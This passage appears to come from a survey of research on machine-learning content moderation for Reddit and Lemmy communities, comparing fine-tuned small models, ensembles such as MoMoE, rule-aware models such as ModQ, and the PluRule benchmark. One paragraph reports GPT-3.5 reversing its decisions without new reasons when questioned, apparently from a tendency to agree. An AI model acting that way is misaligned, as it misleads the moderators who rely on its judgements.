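Testing a model separately on each group at least exposes unequal errors before a community adopts it, but the groups need comparable tests. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that most of the differences in over-flagging between groups disappeared when the test sentences differed only in the group they named. The remaining differences came from reclaimed slurs, which the test suite included for only some of the groups. An auditor who compared only the groups' overall false positive rates would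 have blamed the models for a difference in the test sentences. A small subreddit may also have too few comments from each group to measure anything, and even when it can measure a gap, someone still has to decide which error matters more.

### Choosing whose labels count

Developers usually combine several annotators' labels by majority vote, so a minority that is often outvoted has little influence on the model. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a model's operators choose whose judgement it follows. A neural network learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The operators specify a jury of 12, for instance six women and six men with a certain mix of races and political views. The software draws annotators who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. It does this for 100 different juries, and the median of the 100 averages determines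 the decision on the comment.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of them. The original annotators were 74% white, and the moderators' juries had 2.9 times their share of non-white members. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. The changes fell mostly on contested comments, which pairs of annotators disagreed about 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

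No community tried the changed decisions, so they are not necessarily better. The researchers concede that the method does not enforce fairness, and that someone who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. But the method makes the choice of jurors visible, and the researchers propose that organisations publish the make-up of their juries. Because the network models individuals, it can also represent disagreements within a group, such as those over reclaimed slurs.

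Removals are poorly suited to this method, which needs ratings of the same comment from several people whose backgrounds are known. A removal records a single decision and usually doesn't show who made it. The closest equivalent is an ensemble like Crossmod's, in which each juror is in effect a whole community. A subreddit that leaves out some of the classifiers is choosing a jury, but all it knows about each juror is the community's name.

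### Telling the model where a comment was posted

A word that is an insult in one subreddit may be a friendly greeting in another, so Kurrek and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on comments alone and another on each comment followed by the name of its subreddit. They used 39,811 Reddit comments containing slurs, about half of them derogatory.

| Annotators' label | Comments | Called derogatory, comment only | Called derogatory, with subreddit name |
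|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Reclaimed by the targeted group | 553 | 47.2% | 39.6% |
| Other non-derogatory use, such as quoting | 16,729 | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| Same spelling, different meaning | 1,998 | 6.3% | 5.1% |

False positives fell in all three harmless categories, and the classifier caught as much derogatory use as before. A higher threshold would also have reduced false positives, but it would have missed more abuse. The gain was small, however. For reclaimed slurs it was about 42 comments out of 553, and the classifier still got four in ten wrong. The name changed the decision for 6% of all comments, correcting 1,364 errors and introducing 1,067 new ones.

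A classifier that uses a subreddit's name as a clue to the usual tone there can misjudge comments that break with that tone. It may miss abuse from a hostile visitor to a gay forum, and it is more likely to wrongly flag a gay user who jokes with a reclaimed slur in a hostile subreddit. Kurrek and colleagues also spread each subreddit's comments across the training and test data, so the classifier was usually tested on communities it had already seen labelled comments from. A new community's name would often give it no useful information.

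Kurrek and colleagues tried to fill this gap by adding the names of the five subreddits with the most similar users, but the false positive rate for reclaimed slurs stayed at 39.8%. Their similarity measure may be more useful for choosing source communities. It placed r/gaybros next to three other forums for gay users and grouped anti-trans subreddits separately. Shared users are a better sign of shared attitudes than the vocabulary that ModPair compares, but the measure needs a forum to have regulars already, because it counts only people who have commented at least ten times in a subreddit.

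## 2024–2025: Language models trained on removals and combined across communities

Unlike the fastText classifiers of 2018, language models can use word order and the conversation around a comment. In 2024, a group at the University of Illinois that included Chandrasekharan began fine-tuning small language models on the same 2016–17 removals. They started with one model per subreddit and later had several models vote on each comment.

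### One small model per subreddit

In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took 5,000 removed and 5,000 unremoved comments from each of 15 popular subreddits. For each subreddit, they trained Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo on 8,000 comments and tested them on the other 2,000. These models count as small because they have fewer than 15 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model received a comment, the comment before it and the subreddit's rules, and had to answer "True" if the comment was undesirable and "False" if not.

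The researchers fine-tuned the models with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to them. The adapted model replaces a matrix W with W + 2BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 131,072 at the size the researchers chose. A platform could so keep one copy of the base model and a much smaller file of corrections for each community.

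For comparison, they gave the same prompt to larger models without any fine-tuning. The table shows averages over the 15 subreddits.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, fine-tuned | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 77.2% | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 72.5% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 76.3% | 44.7% |
| Command R+ | 60.5% | 85.5% | 22.8% |

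GPT-4o's flags were about as precise as Mistral's, but it missed more than half of the removed comments. In r/askscience it found only 13% of them, while Mistral found 76%. Adding two or four randomly chosen examples to the prompt made little difference.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o. The fine-tuned models were trained on data in which half the comments had been removed, the same proportion as in the test, but GPT-4o was not told to expect so many violations. The rules in the prompt were also a poor guide, because they dated from about 2024 and the moderation decisions from 2016–17. Reddit's interface supplies only the current rules. This mismatch matters less for a model already trained on 8,000 of those decisions.

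Zhan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's recall fell from 55.7% to 44.7% between its May and August 2024 releases. Moderation in a community that relies on a company's model can therefore become more lenient even if the community changes nothing.

To make the test more realistic, they reduced the share of removed comments to 10%, 5% and 1% in r/changemyview and r/AskReddit. Mistral's AUC averaged about 0.79 across both subreddits, and GPT-4o's about 0.69. These results add very little because AUC doesn't depend on the base rate and, for a model that only answers yes or no, equals accuracy on balanced data. Balanced accuracy in these subreddits averaged 78% for Mistral and 68% for GPT-4o.

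Precision depends on the share of comments that moderators remove. If the average rates in the table held where moderators remove 5% of comments, only about 15% of Mistral's flags, 14% of GPT-4o's and 24% of Command R+'s would match a removal. Some of the other flags would mark violations that no moderator had seen. Still, I doubt the researchers' suggestion that the larger models are precise enough to remove comments automatically.

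### Using another subreddit's model

The researchers then tested each model on the other 14 subreddits. They kept the source subreddit's rules in the prompt because they assumed the target subreddit's rules were unavailable. They discuss three targets in detail.

| Target | Best model trained on the target | Best borrowed model | Source of the best borrowed model | Average borrowed model | GPT-4o |
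|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/IAmA | 79.6% | 75% | r/politics | 63.7% | 72.5% |
| r/askscience | 74.5% | 65% | r/science or r/history | 58% | 54.1% |
| r/movies | 85.0% | 80% | r/aww or r/nba | 68.6% | 79.8% |

The best borrowed model was 5 to 10 points less accurate than the target community's own model and at least as accurate as GPT-4o. But the researchers picked it from 42 candidates (14 sources and three kinds of model) using the target's removals. A community that picked a source at random would, on average, have done better with GPT-4o in two of the three cases. In r/IAmA, the average borrowed model was barely more accurate than a program that never flags anything. Such a program would be right about 60% of the time, because the published precision and recall imply that about 60% of the test comments there had not been removed.

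A new community therefore needs some way to choose whose model to use. Its own model, once it has enough data, and a model from a similar community both worked less well than one might expect.

### When a borrowed model beats the community's own

In r/AskReddit, models from ten other communities were more accurate than the subreddit's own Llama and Gemma models, and seven beat its own Mistral model. This is probably because r/AskReddit's removals are hard to learn from. Its own Llama model was right only 54.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Every model had the same number of training examples, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference. If moderators remove comments for reasons that the text doesn't show, such as a user's history or the deletion of a whole thread, a model trained on those decisions learns mostly noise. A model from a community with more predictable moderators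 at least learns to recognise insults.

This explanation fits the models that transferred best. Those trained on r/changemyview, r/nba and r/movies averaged between 64.6% and 67.8% on other subreddits, and the researchers call them "meta-experts". Fine-tuned models predicted their own subreddit's removals best in these three communities, which were also where GPT-4o was most accurate without any training. Their moderators presumably remove many comments that almost anyone would recognise as violations.

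If so, a new community might do well to borrow from the source with the most accurate in-domain model. It could choose that source without having any moderation decisions of its own, because the accuracy is measured on the source's data. Zhan and colleagues did not test this idea, and three subreddits are not much evidence for it.

### Why similarity was a poor guide

For each target, the researchers checked whether the most similar sources also supplied the most accurate models. They measured similarity by relative number of subscribers, by the subreddits' descriptions, and by their rules. They compared the texts by converting each into a vector and measuring the angle between the vectors.

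The 135 tests covered every combination of 15 targets, three kinds of model and three measures. Four showed a statistically significant positive correlation, fewer than the about seven expected by chance alone at the 5% level.

Each target has only 14 possible sources, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be significant, so the test for any one subreddit could easily have missed a moderate effect. The average of the published correlations over all targets and models gives a better idea of the overall effect. It is 0.11 for rules, 0.08 for descriptions and −0.08 for size. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in accuracy.

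Two of the measures have problems. The size measure divides the source's subscribers by the target's. For any one target, this ranks the sources from smallest to largest, so it tests whether larger sources are better, not whether similar-sized ones are. The comparison of rules again uses rules from about 2024, although the removals date from 2016–17.

Even with the right rules, the link could be weak, because comparing written rules doesn't reveal the differences in enforcement that Kim and colleagues found. Shared vocabulary worked much better for ModPair on the Fediverse, but in that study one automatic scorer had labelled every server's posts.

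The safest way to choose a model is probably to test several on the target community's own moderation decisions, which takes far fewer examples than training one. With 200 labelled comments, the standard error of an accuracy of 75% is √(0.75 × 0.25/200), or about 3 percentage points. That is small enough to rule out bad sources but not to distinguish between two good ones.

### The four steps of MoMoE

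A community that can't tell which source is best can let several of them vote. The same group built a system for this, described in *MoMoE*, whose name stands for Mixture of Moderation Experts. It handles each comment in four steps:

1. **Allocate.** The system gives each expert a weight according to how relevant it seems to the comment.
2. **Predict.** Each selected expert, a fine-tuned Llama or Mistral model, votes to remove or keep the comment.
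3. **Aggregate.** The system combines the votes, either by adding up the weights of the experts that voted for removal or by a simple majority.
4. **Explain.** GPT-4o turns the record of weights and votes into a short note for moderators.

The researchers trained two kinds of expert. Seven community experts each learned from the removals of one subreddit: r/politics, r/changemyview, r/science, r/AskHistorians, r/anime, r/Games or r/AskReddit. Five violation experts each learned from one type of violation across all seven subreddits: incivility, low-effort or off-topic comments, bad-faith or unsupported arguments, spam and misinformation, or breaches of a forum's procedures.

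Reddit's data don't show which rule a removed comment broke, so the researchers had GPT-4o guess, telling it to name the most likely rule even if the comment seemed to break none. In a check of 140 comments, GPT-4o chose the right rule 87% of the time. The researchers then sorted the rules into the five types by hand. They sorted some oddly, putting an r/anime rule against explicit sexual content under bad-faith arguments and an r/AskHistorians rule against comments that are only jokes under spam.

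The researchers read 120 of the notes from the explanation step and found that all of them reported the votes correctly. But each note also quotes the words that supposedly led to the decision, and those are GPT-4o's guess, since the experts output only "True" or "False". The researchers did not test whether the notes help moderators.

### A weighted vote

One way to set the weights is to measure how similar a comment is, on average, to the comments from each source. The system then converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1:

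wₖ = e^(sₖ/0.1)/(e^(s₁/0.1) + … + e^(sₙ/0.1))

where sₖ is the similarity to source k. Suppose there are three experts and the similarities are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. The weights are then roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the experts vote remove, keep and remove, the score for removal is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7

This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system removes the comment. A simple majority vote would also remove it, by two to one. The two methods can differ when one expert has more than half the weight. With weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 and votes of keep, remove and remove, the score is 0.4, so the comment stays up even though two of the three experts voted to remove it.

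The other way to set the weights is to train a classifier to predict which of the seven subreddits a comment came from, and use its probabilities. In 73% of decisions on new subreddits, the classifier gave one community expert more than half the weight, so the other votes made no difference. The r/AskReddit expert most often decided alone, and it was also the worst of the seven at predicting its own moderators' decisions. This may partly explain why, with Llama experts and weighted voting, this method reached an average F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the similarity method.

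In MoMoE, majority voting worked better than weighted voting for the community experts, and results generally improved as more experts voted. When all seven vote and each vote counts equally, the weights have no effect, and MoMoE works much like Crossmod, with fewer communities and better classifiers.

### Results on 30 other subreddits

The researchers tested MoMoE on 30 English-speaking subreddits that had supplied none of its training data. All 30 came from the 100 subreddits in the original removal dataset, so the test included none of the small communities that most need to borrow a model.

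| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| MoMoE, community experts (Mistral, majority vote) | 0.72 |
| MoMoE, violation experts (best version) | 0.67 |
| One Mistral model trained on all seven sources | 0.656 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o | 0.521 |
| Detoxify, a toxicity classifier | 0.38 |

Several community models voting together did better than one model trained on the same communities' combined data. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that pooling data lowers accuracy, although here the separate models came from communities other than the target community.

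However, flagging every comment in a balanced test gives an F1 of 0.667. The violation experts only equal that score, and the pooled model and GPT-4o fall below it. This doesn't make them useless, because F1 on balanced data favors models that flag too much, as the published precision and recall show. The next table uses Llama experts with weighted voting and similarity-based weights, the setting for which the researchers discuss these figures. I calculated the last two columns from the averages, so they are approximate.

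| System | F1 | Recall | Precision, balanced test | Acceptable comments flagged | Precision if 5% of comments are removable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 38% | 82% | 8% | 19% |
| Community experts | 0.67 | 73% | 63% | 43% | 8% |
| Violation experts | 0.64 | 80% | 53% | 71% | 6% |
| Flag everything | 0.67 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 5% |

Judging by the figures, GPT-4o was right about 65% of the time on balanced data, the same as the Llama community experts, although its F1 was much lower. It missed most violations, while the experts flagged a large share of harmless comments.

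The researchers also tested the strongest version, Mistral community experts with majority voting, on data in which moderators had removed 5% of comments. They chose the subreddits where MoMoE had done best and worst. In r/Overwatch, a forum for a video game, the AUC was 0.90 and the macro-F1 0.49. In r/hillaryclinton, they were 0.71 and 0.47. A program that never flagged anything would also get a macro-F1 of about 0.49. The high AUC in r/Overwatch suggests that the votes rank comments well there, but that a simple majority is too low a threshold. Requiring six votes out of seven, for example, would reduce false flags. Moderators could also sort their queue by the number of votes.

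On these data the pooled Mistral model had a lower AUC than MoMoE, but I would not rely on the size of the gap. For r/Overwatch, the paper reports the pooled model's AUC as 0.85 alongside the majority voting results and 0.71 alongside the weighted voting results. These figures should be the same, because a single model has no votes to combine. The difference is too large to come from random sampling, and the paper doesn't explain it.

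### Community experts or violation experts?

With Llama experts and weighted voting, the community version's F1 ranged from 0.45 in r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 in r/Overwatch. The violation version's F1 varied less, from 0.58 in r/pokemontrades to 0.69 in r/DestinyTheGame. With Mistral experts, F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 for the community version and from 0.66 to 0.72 for the violation version.

This difference makes sense because community experts can do very well when a target community resembles one of the sources and badly when it doesn't, while violation experts detect things most communities object to, such as insults and spam. If so, a community that can test the system on its own decisions should try community experts, which can perform better at their best. One that can't should use violation experts, which are unlikely to fail badly.

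I think the violation experts' F1 scores are steady across subreddits mostly because the experts flag too many comments. A program that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.667 in every balanced test. The Llama violation experts came fairly close to doing that, flagging about 71% of acceptable comments. The Mistral violation experts' F1 averaged 0.67, with a standard deviation between subreddits of 0.00 under one weighting method and 0.01 under the other. Real skill at spotting violations would surely vary more between subreddits as different as r/depression and r/nba.

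Suppose a community receives 1,000 comments a day and 50 break a rule. At the average rates for Llama, community experts would catch about 37 of the violations and wrongly flag about 407 comments. Violation experts would catch about 40 and wrongly flag about 674. With violation experts, moderators would have to read about 270 more comments to find three or four more violations. The researchers recommend violation experts only where a person reviews the flags.

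Community experts therefore look like the better choice even for a cautious team, but the team should first check them against a few hundred of its own decisions, in case they do as badly there as on r/hillaryclinton. It's hard to tell in advance which communities they will do badly on. The 2018 study of norms had put r/hillaryclinton in the same group as r/politics, one of MoMoE's seven sources, but having a source from the same group evidently didn't help. A forum for one candidate's supporters may remove criticism of that candidate, which a general politics forum allows.

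Violation experts have one advantage that F1 doesn't measure. A community can turn off the expert for low-effort comments and keep the one for incivility, whereas with community experts it has to accept or reject another community's standards as a whole. For this flexibility to be worthwhile, violation experts would need a much stricter threshold and probably better training labels.

### Newer tests

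No one seems to have repeated either study with recent removals. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and far stronger models have since replaced it, so the size of its disadvantage is weak evidence of how well prompting a current model would work. The closest follow-up, *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), is by the same group and again uses comments from 2016–17, but it predicts popularity instead of removal. It uses 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits to test whether models can distinguish the highest-scoring 5% in each community from the lowest-scoring 70%.

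Trained models again outperformed prompted ones. ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, reached an AUC of 0.74 with a separate model for each subreddit and 0.73 with one pooled model. The best result for GPT-4o was 0.62, and GPT-5 mini, which reasons before answering, did no better. Across the four types of classifier that Goyal and colleagues trained both ways, separate models scored only 0.01 to 0.04 higher than pooled ones. A simple logistic regression trained on each subreddit scored 0.69, while the fine-tuned small language models scored 0.64 and 0.65 when given only the comment. Much of the benefit seems to come from training on the community's own data, regardless of the type of model.

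A 2025 contest on Reddit's community rules offers some independent evidence for combining models. *Jigsaw Agile Community Rules 15th Solution + α* (s.konishi, 2025) describes a team's ensemble of seven models, which scored 0.927 on the final test, compared with 0.914 for its best single model. The team mixed different types of model, including some that scored poorly on their own, so that their mistakes would differ. MoMoE's experts all share a base model and a training method, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. The contest team also averaged its models' rankings of the comments instead of their probabilities, which weren't on a common scale.

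The newer comparisons on removals use a harder task, in which a model must name the rule that a comment broke or answer that it broke none. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from moderators' written explanations in 1,989 subreddits, many of them far smaller than MoMoE's targets. GPT-5.2 was right about 58% of the time, while always answering "no rules broken" would have scored 50%. It did best on rules that most communities share, scoring 69% for civility and 63% for self-promotion, compared with 44% for relevance and 43% for low-effort comments. Models may do better with more information about the community than its rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports that, on almost the same test, adding similar past decisions from the same subreddit raised one newer model's accuracy from 48.4% to 53.6%.

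## 2021–2026: Giving a model the new community's own rules and past cases

A model that is given the target community's rules along with the comment can classify the same comment differently for communities that disagree, which a classifier given only the comment cannot do. It needs no past decisions from the target community, so it suits a new forum that has rules but no removals yet. Reddit's Rules Hub uses the same idea. This approach works only if the rules describe what the moderators actually remove and the model applies them as the moderators would.

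### Matching comments to rules

To train a model on rules, researchers need to know which rule each removed comment broke. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2021) took this information from moderators' public replies. The researchers searched the 100,000 most popular subreddits for replies that cited a rule by number or quoted it, and recovered the text of about 20,000 of the removed comments. They added about 32,000 comments that moderators had left up on the same posts. In this dataset, NormVio, only 55% of the removals were for incivility or hate speech. Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, missed 42% of the violations.

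The researchers first trained nine BERT classifiers, one for each broad type of rule, such as spam or harassment. Adding the subreddit's name to the comment helped most, and the best version reached a macro-F1 of 79%. They also trained a single model that read a comment together with the text of one rule and predicted whether the comment broke it. Its training data included removed comments paired with the wrong rule, such as a referral code paired with a ban on politics, to teach it to tell rules apart. In use, the model checks a comment against each of the subreddit's rules in turn.

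A model like this can at least try to apply a rule it has never seen. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues did not test how well it would do this. They split the comments at random, so many subreddits supplied both training and test comments. Most subreddits supplied very few comments. *CPL-NoViD* (2023), which presents a later model trained on the same data, reports 2,310 subreddits in the dataset, or an average of about nine removed comments each.

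### Prompting a general model with the rules

General-purpose language models made it possible to skip training a moderation model. *Watch Your Language* tested GPT-3.5 on the 2016–17 removal data from 95 subreddits, using 500 removed and 500 unremoved comments from each. The prompt contained the subreddit's description and comment rules. In the median subreddit, accuracy was 64%, precision 83% and recall 40%. Accuracy was highest in r/movies, at 82%.

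GPT-3.5's main fault in r/askscience was that it left almost everything up. It found only 11% of the removed comments, although 87% of its flags were correct. Its accuracy there was 38%, which can't come from balanced data, because a model whose flags are mostly correct must score above 50% when half the comments are removals. The published figures fit a test in which about two thirds of the comments were removals.

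In the three subreddits where the researchers tried it, adding Reddit's sitewide etiquette to the prompt or asking the model to reason step by step changed accuracy by two points at most. As in the later tests of GPT-4o, the rules were several years newer than the removals. The model cited 87% of the rules that restrict behaviour at least once, but only 77% of those that tell users what to do. The researchers suggest that moderators might phrase rules as prohibitions. However, they did not test this by rewording any rules, and the two kinds of rule may cover different behaviour.

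*LLM-Mod* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on whole posts, including violations chosen because a keyword filter would miss them. The model passed 554 of 600 acceptable posts (92.3%) but caught only 62 of 144 violations (43.1%). It recognised a hypothetical question in r/AskHistorians, which can be identified by its form. It missed a post in r/changemyview whose author described a friend's opinion, although the rules there require users to post their own.

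Both percentages come from somewhat artificial data. Reddit doesn't give outsiders access to removed posts, so the researchers found only 36 of the violations on the site. They wrote another 47 and edited 61 that ChatGPT had drafted. The model caught between 38% and 48% of each of these three groups, so the invented posts don't seem to have distorted the result much. The acceptable posts may have been unusually easy, since they all came from Reddit's list of currently popular posts. Only two subreddits supplied both acceptable and rule-breaking posts, so the two percentages mostly describe different communities.

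The model's explanations were also unreliable. When the researchers told it which rule a post broke, it could consistently point to the offending passage. But when they asked how confident it was, it often reversed its decision without giving a new reason. A moderator who questions such a model may therefore get answers that reflect its tendency to agree more than the content of the post.

### ModQ: which rule does this comment break?

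Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for It*, went back to training a small model, but gave it the community's whole list of rules at once. Their system, ModQ, treats moderation as a question about which of the rules, if any, a comment breaks. It has two versions, both built on BERT:

- **ModQ-Extract** reads the comment and the list of rules as one text, and marks where the answer starts and ends in the list. If the marked passage covers parts of two rules, the software picks the rule it covers more fully.
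- **ModQ-Select** scores the comment against each rule separately and picks the rule with the highest score.

While training ModQ-Extract, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules so that the model couldn't learn, for example, that rule 3 is usually the answer. They also left out one rule at random, sometimes the correct one, so that the model wouldn't memorise a community's list. Training needs only one graphics card and takes roughly half an hour per pass through the data.

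The researchers used NormVio for Reddit and collected a second dataset from Lemmy, a Fediverse platform that works much like Reddit. Lemmy publishes its moderation logs, including the moderators' reasons, and the researchers could recover the rules that applied when a moderator removed a comment. Most Reddit studies, by contrast, have a mismatch between the dates of the rules and the dates of the removals. The Lemmy data contain 19,016 removed comments and 21,518 acceptable ones from 413 communities.

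To compare ModQ with older systems, Samory and colleagues grouped the rules into categories and calculated a macro-F1 for each category. In the table, NormVio is the older classifier that is given the community's name but not its rules. Naive Bayes is a simple word-count model trained separately for each community. It isn't given the rules either.

| Category | Reddit, NormVio | Reddit, ModQ-Select | Lemmy, Naive Bayes | Lemmy, NormVio | Lemmy, ModQ-Select |
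|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule broken | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Incivility | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Spam | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Off-topic | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Publishing private details | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

ModQ-Select separated acceptable comments from violations only slightly better than a model that is not given the rules, by 0.01 on Reddit and 0.03 on Lemmy. Even the word-count model did fairly well on Lemmy. In a community that supplied training data, most of the accuracy evidently comes from training on its past removals.

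The category scores also overstate how well models detect each category, because half of macro-F1 comes from recognising comments outside it. Only about 3% of the Reddit comments were off-topic, so almost any model does very well on the other 97%. ModQ-Select's macro-F1 of 0.80 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.61 on the off-topic comments.

Giving a model the rules should matter more when it has no past decisions to rely on, so the researchers kept 20 Lemmy communities out of the training data, along with 20 rules from the remaining communities. Both versions of ModQ did worse on these than on communities and rules included in training, but they still beat NormVio and CPL-NoViD in nearly every category. Their lead was larger for the unseen rules than for the unseen communities. No comparable test has been published for Reddit.

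The test with unseen rules may have been easier than it sounds. Samory and colleagues counted the same text in two communities as two rules, so "Be civil" could be an unseen rule in one community even if the training data included it from another. The test still resembles the situation of many new communities, which often adopt familiar rules, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would handle a rule that no other community has.

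### PluRule and the score of 58%

PluRule, the 1,989-subreddit test on which GPT-5.2 was right about 58% of the time, uses a similar question but is much harder. Kachwala and colleagues started with about 10 million moderator comments, kept those that closely matched exactly one of the subreddit's rules, and used a language model to confirm that the moderator was announcing a violation. This produced 13,371 violations in nine main languages.

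Each violation is paired with an acceptable comment from the same discussion, the one that shares the most preceding conversation with it. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognising heated topics. The model judges the two comments separately, choosing from all of the subreddit's rules plus "No rules broken".

Always choosing "No rules broken" scores 50% without catching any violations. GPT-5.2, given the whole discussion and any images, named the correct rule for 42.6% of violations and passed 72.7% of acceptable comments. In a community where 50 of 1,000 comments break a rule, it would name the correct rule for about 21 violations and wrongly flag about 259 acceptable comments. Including the discussion and images raised its score by less than three points compared with giving it only the comment and the rules.

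Comparing the model with that 50% baseline understates how much it has learned. Subreddits have between seven and eight rules on average, so random guessing would score about 12%. Kachwala and colleagues also calculated a version of the score in which violations count twice as much as acceptable comments. They report that every model does worse on it, with GPT-5.2 falling to 52.6%. But the program that never flags anything falls further, to 33.3%, so GPT-5.2's lead grows from about 8 points to 19.

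### When the model names the wrong rule

An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the same rule as the moderator. In one example from r/santamonica, one user said another must work for a developer and called the developer a "right wing a-hole". The moderator cited a rule against accusing people of being paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, which seems a good reason to remove the comment, but the test counts it as an error. The dataset excludes cases where the moderator's reply resembled several rules, but it still includes comments that break several.

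The published results for GPT-5.2 don't separate violations it missed from those it flagged under the wrong rule. Mazzoni and Failla do separate them for Jev, a model that reads ordinary text but returns a choice and a probability instead of writing an answer. In six large subreddits, Jev flagged 60% of violations when given only the rules, but named the right rule for 37% of all violations, so nearly four in ten of the violations it flagged counted as errors. Those flags are still useful to a team that wants help filling its moderation queue, but much less useful for automatically telling a user which rule they broke.

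The multiple-choice format may cause some errors. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models like Jev on artificial rules, such as one that requires a certain answer whenever a code word appears. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rules 85% to 96% of the time overall. But when a rule required two code words together, one model followed it in 48% of cases when choosing from a list and in 100% when giving a probability for a yes-or-no question. Real rules are far vaguer, so a model has more ways to go wrong.

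### How reliable are the labels?

Three of PluRule's creators checked 100 of the matches between moderators' comments and rules, and agreed with 96. It is less certain that the comments labelled acceptable broke no rule, because the researchers knew only that no moderator had replied to them. If 6% did break a rule, roughly the share that Park, Seering and Bernstein estimated for unremoved comments in 2016–17, a perfect judge would still score about 95%. The true share could be higher, because when several comments were equally close to the violation, the researchers preferred those that other users had scored low. But such errors can't explain most of the gap between 58% and 100%.

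The age of the rules is a bigger unknown, because the comments date from 2005 to early 2023 but the rules are those of November 2025. Ye and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of rules changed in any week. Even at 0.25% a week, almost a third of rules would change in three years, though many edits would be trivial. The matching step removes violations of rules that have disappeared, but it can't remove newer rules from the list of options. A model might correctly choose a rule that didn't exist when the moderator acted, or flag a comment that was acceptable at the time.

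PluRule also omits violations that moderators removed without a public explanation. The researchers think this leaves out many of the most serious ones. If so, the test contains a larger share of borderline cases than a real queue does, and a model might catch more violations in practice.

### Adding similar past cases

Written rules leave out much of what moderators know, such as how much self-promotion they consider excessive. Showing a model past decisions can supply some of this knowledge without retraining. Mazzoni and Failla tested this in October 2026 by giving Jev the five most similar past comments from the same subreddit as precedents, with the moderators' decision on each.

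| Test and information given to Jev | Exact accuracy | Violations matched to the right rule | Acceptable comments passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six large subreddits, rules only | 52.7% | 37.1% | 68.3% |
| Six large subreddits, rules and precedents | 65.1% | 62.3% | 67.8% |
| Six large subreddits, precedents only | 72.5% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Wider test set, rules only | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Wider test set, rules and precedents | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
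| Wider test set, precedents only | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% |

In the six large subreddits, which included r/changemyview and r/excel, precedents raised exact accuracy by 12.35 percentage points. A little over half of this gain came from better decisions about whether a comment broke any rule, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 71.1%. The rest came from naming the right rule for violations that Jev would have flagged anyway. With or without precedents, Jev flagged about a third of acceptable comments.

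In this experiment, the precedents could come from any other discussion pair in the dataset, including other test cases. Precedents still raised accuracy by 11 to 13 points when they came only from the official training data. Some precedents may have been newer than the comment in question, which couldn't happen on a live site.

Jev did even better in these subreddits when it was given precedents but no written rules, partly because it then had to choose only between "No rules broken" and the rules that appeared in the five precedents. But when the researchers kept that short list and added the text of the rules, accuracy fell slightly, from 72.5% to 71.1%. In a test on Facebook's hate speech policy, Jev also did slightly better when arbitrary codes replaced the policy names in the precedents, so it was probably relying more on the examples than on the meaning of the labels.

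The gain was smaller on the wider test set, at 5.2 points. Many of its communities had no precedents, since only 861 of the 1,989 subreddits appear in the training data. The other 1,128 had a single pair each, which went into the test set, and these pairs make up about 40% of it. If precedents made no difference on those pairs, the average gain on the rest was between 8 and 9 points.

The missing precedents also explain why Jev scored highest on the wider set when it used precedents alone. In a subreddit without precedents, its only available answer was "No rules broken", which is right for half of the comments. Its score of 58.3% was slightly above GPT-5.2's best, but it identified the right rule for only about a quarter of violations.

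Precedents don't help every model. They lowered the accuracy of Laya, an open-source alternative to Jev, by 1.4 points in the six subreddits and raised it by 1.4 points on the wider set. The choice of examples probably matters too. In Goyal and colleagues' study of community values, GPT-4o predicted which comments a community would upvote, and three labelled examples not chosen for similarity raised its AUC only from 0.58 to 0.60. Zhan and colleagues found that random examples made little difference to moderation. Mazzoni and Failla did not compare similar precedents with random ones, so their study can't confirm that precedents helped because they were similar.

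No general-purpose model newer than GPT-5.2 appears to have a published score on PluRule. Much stronger models are now available and may apply rules better, but someone would still have to give them a community's unwritten standards.

### Which rules are hard?

Accuracy differs greatly between types of rule. The table combines results for GPT-5.2, which saw the whole discussion, with results for Jev, which saw only the comment. For this breakdown Mazzoni and Failla used a longer version of Jev's prompt, which scored a few points higher overall.

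| Type of rule | Pairs in the test | GPT-5.2 | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civility | 467 | 69% | 62% | 65% |
| Self-promotion | 385 | 63% | 59% | 61% |
| Spoilers | 105 | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Hate speech | 72 | 53% | 54% | 57% |
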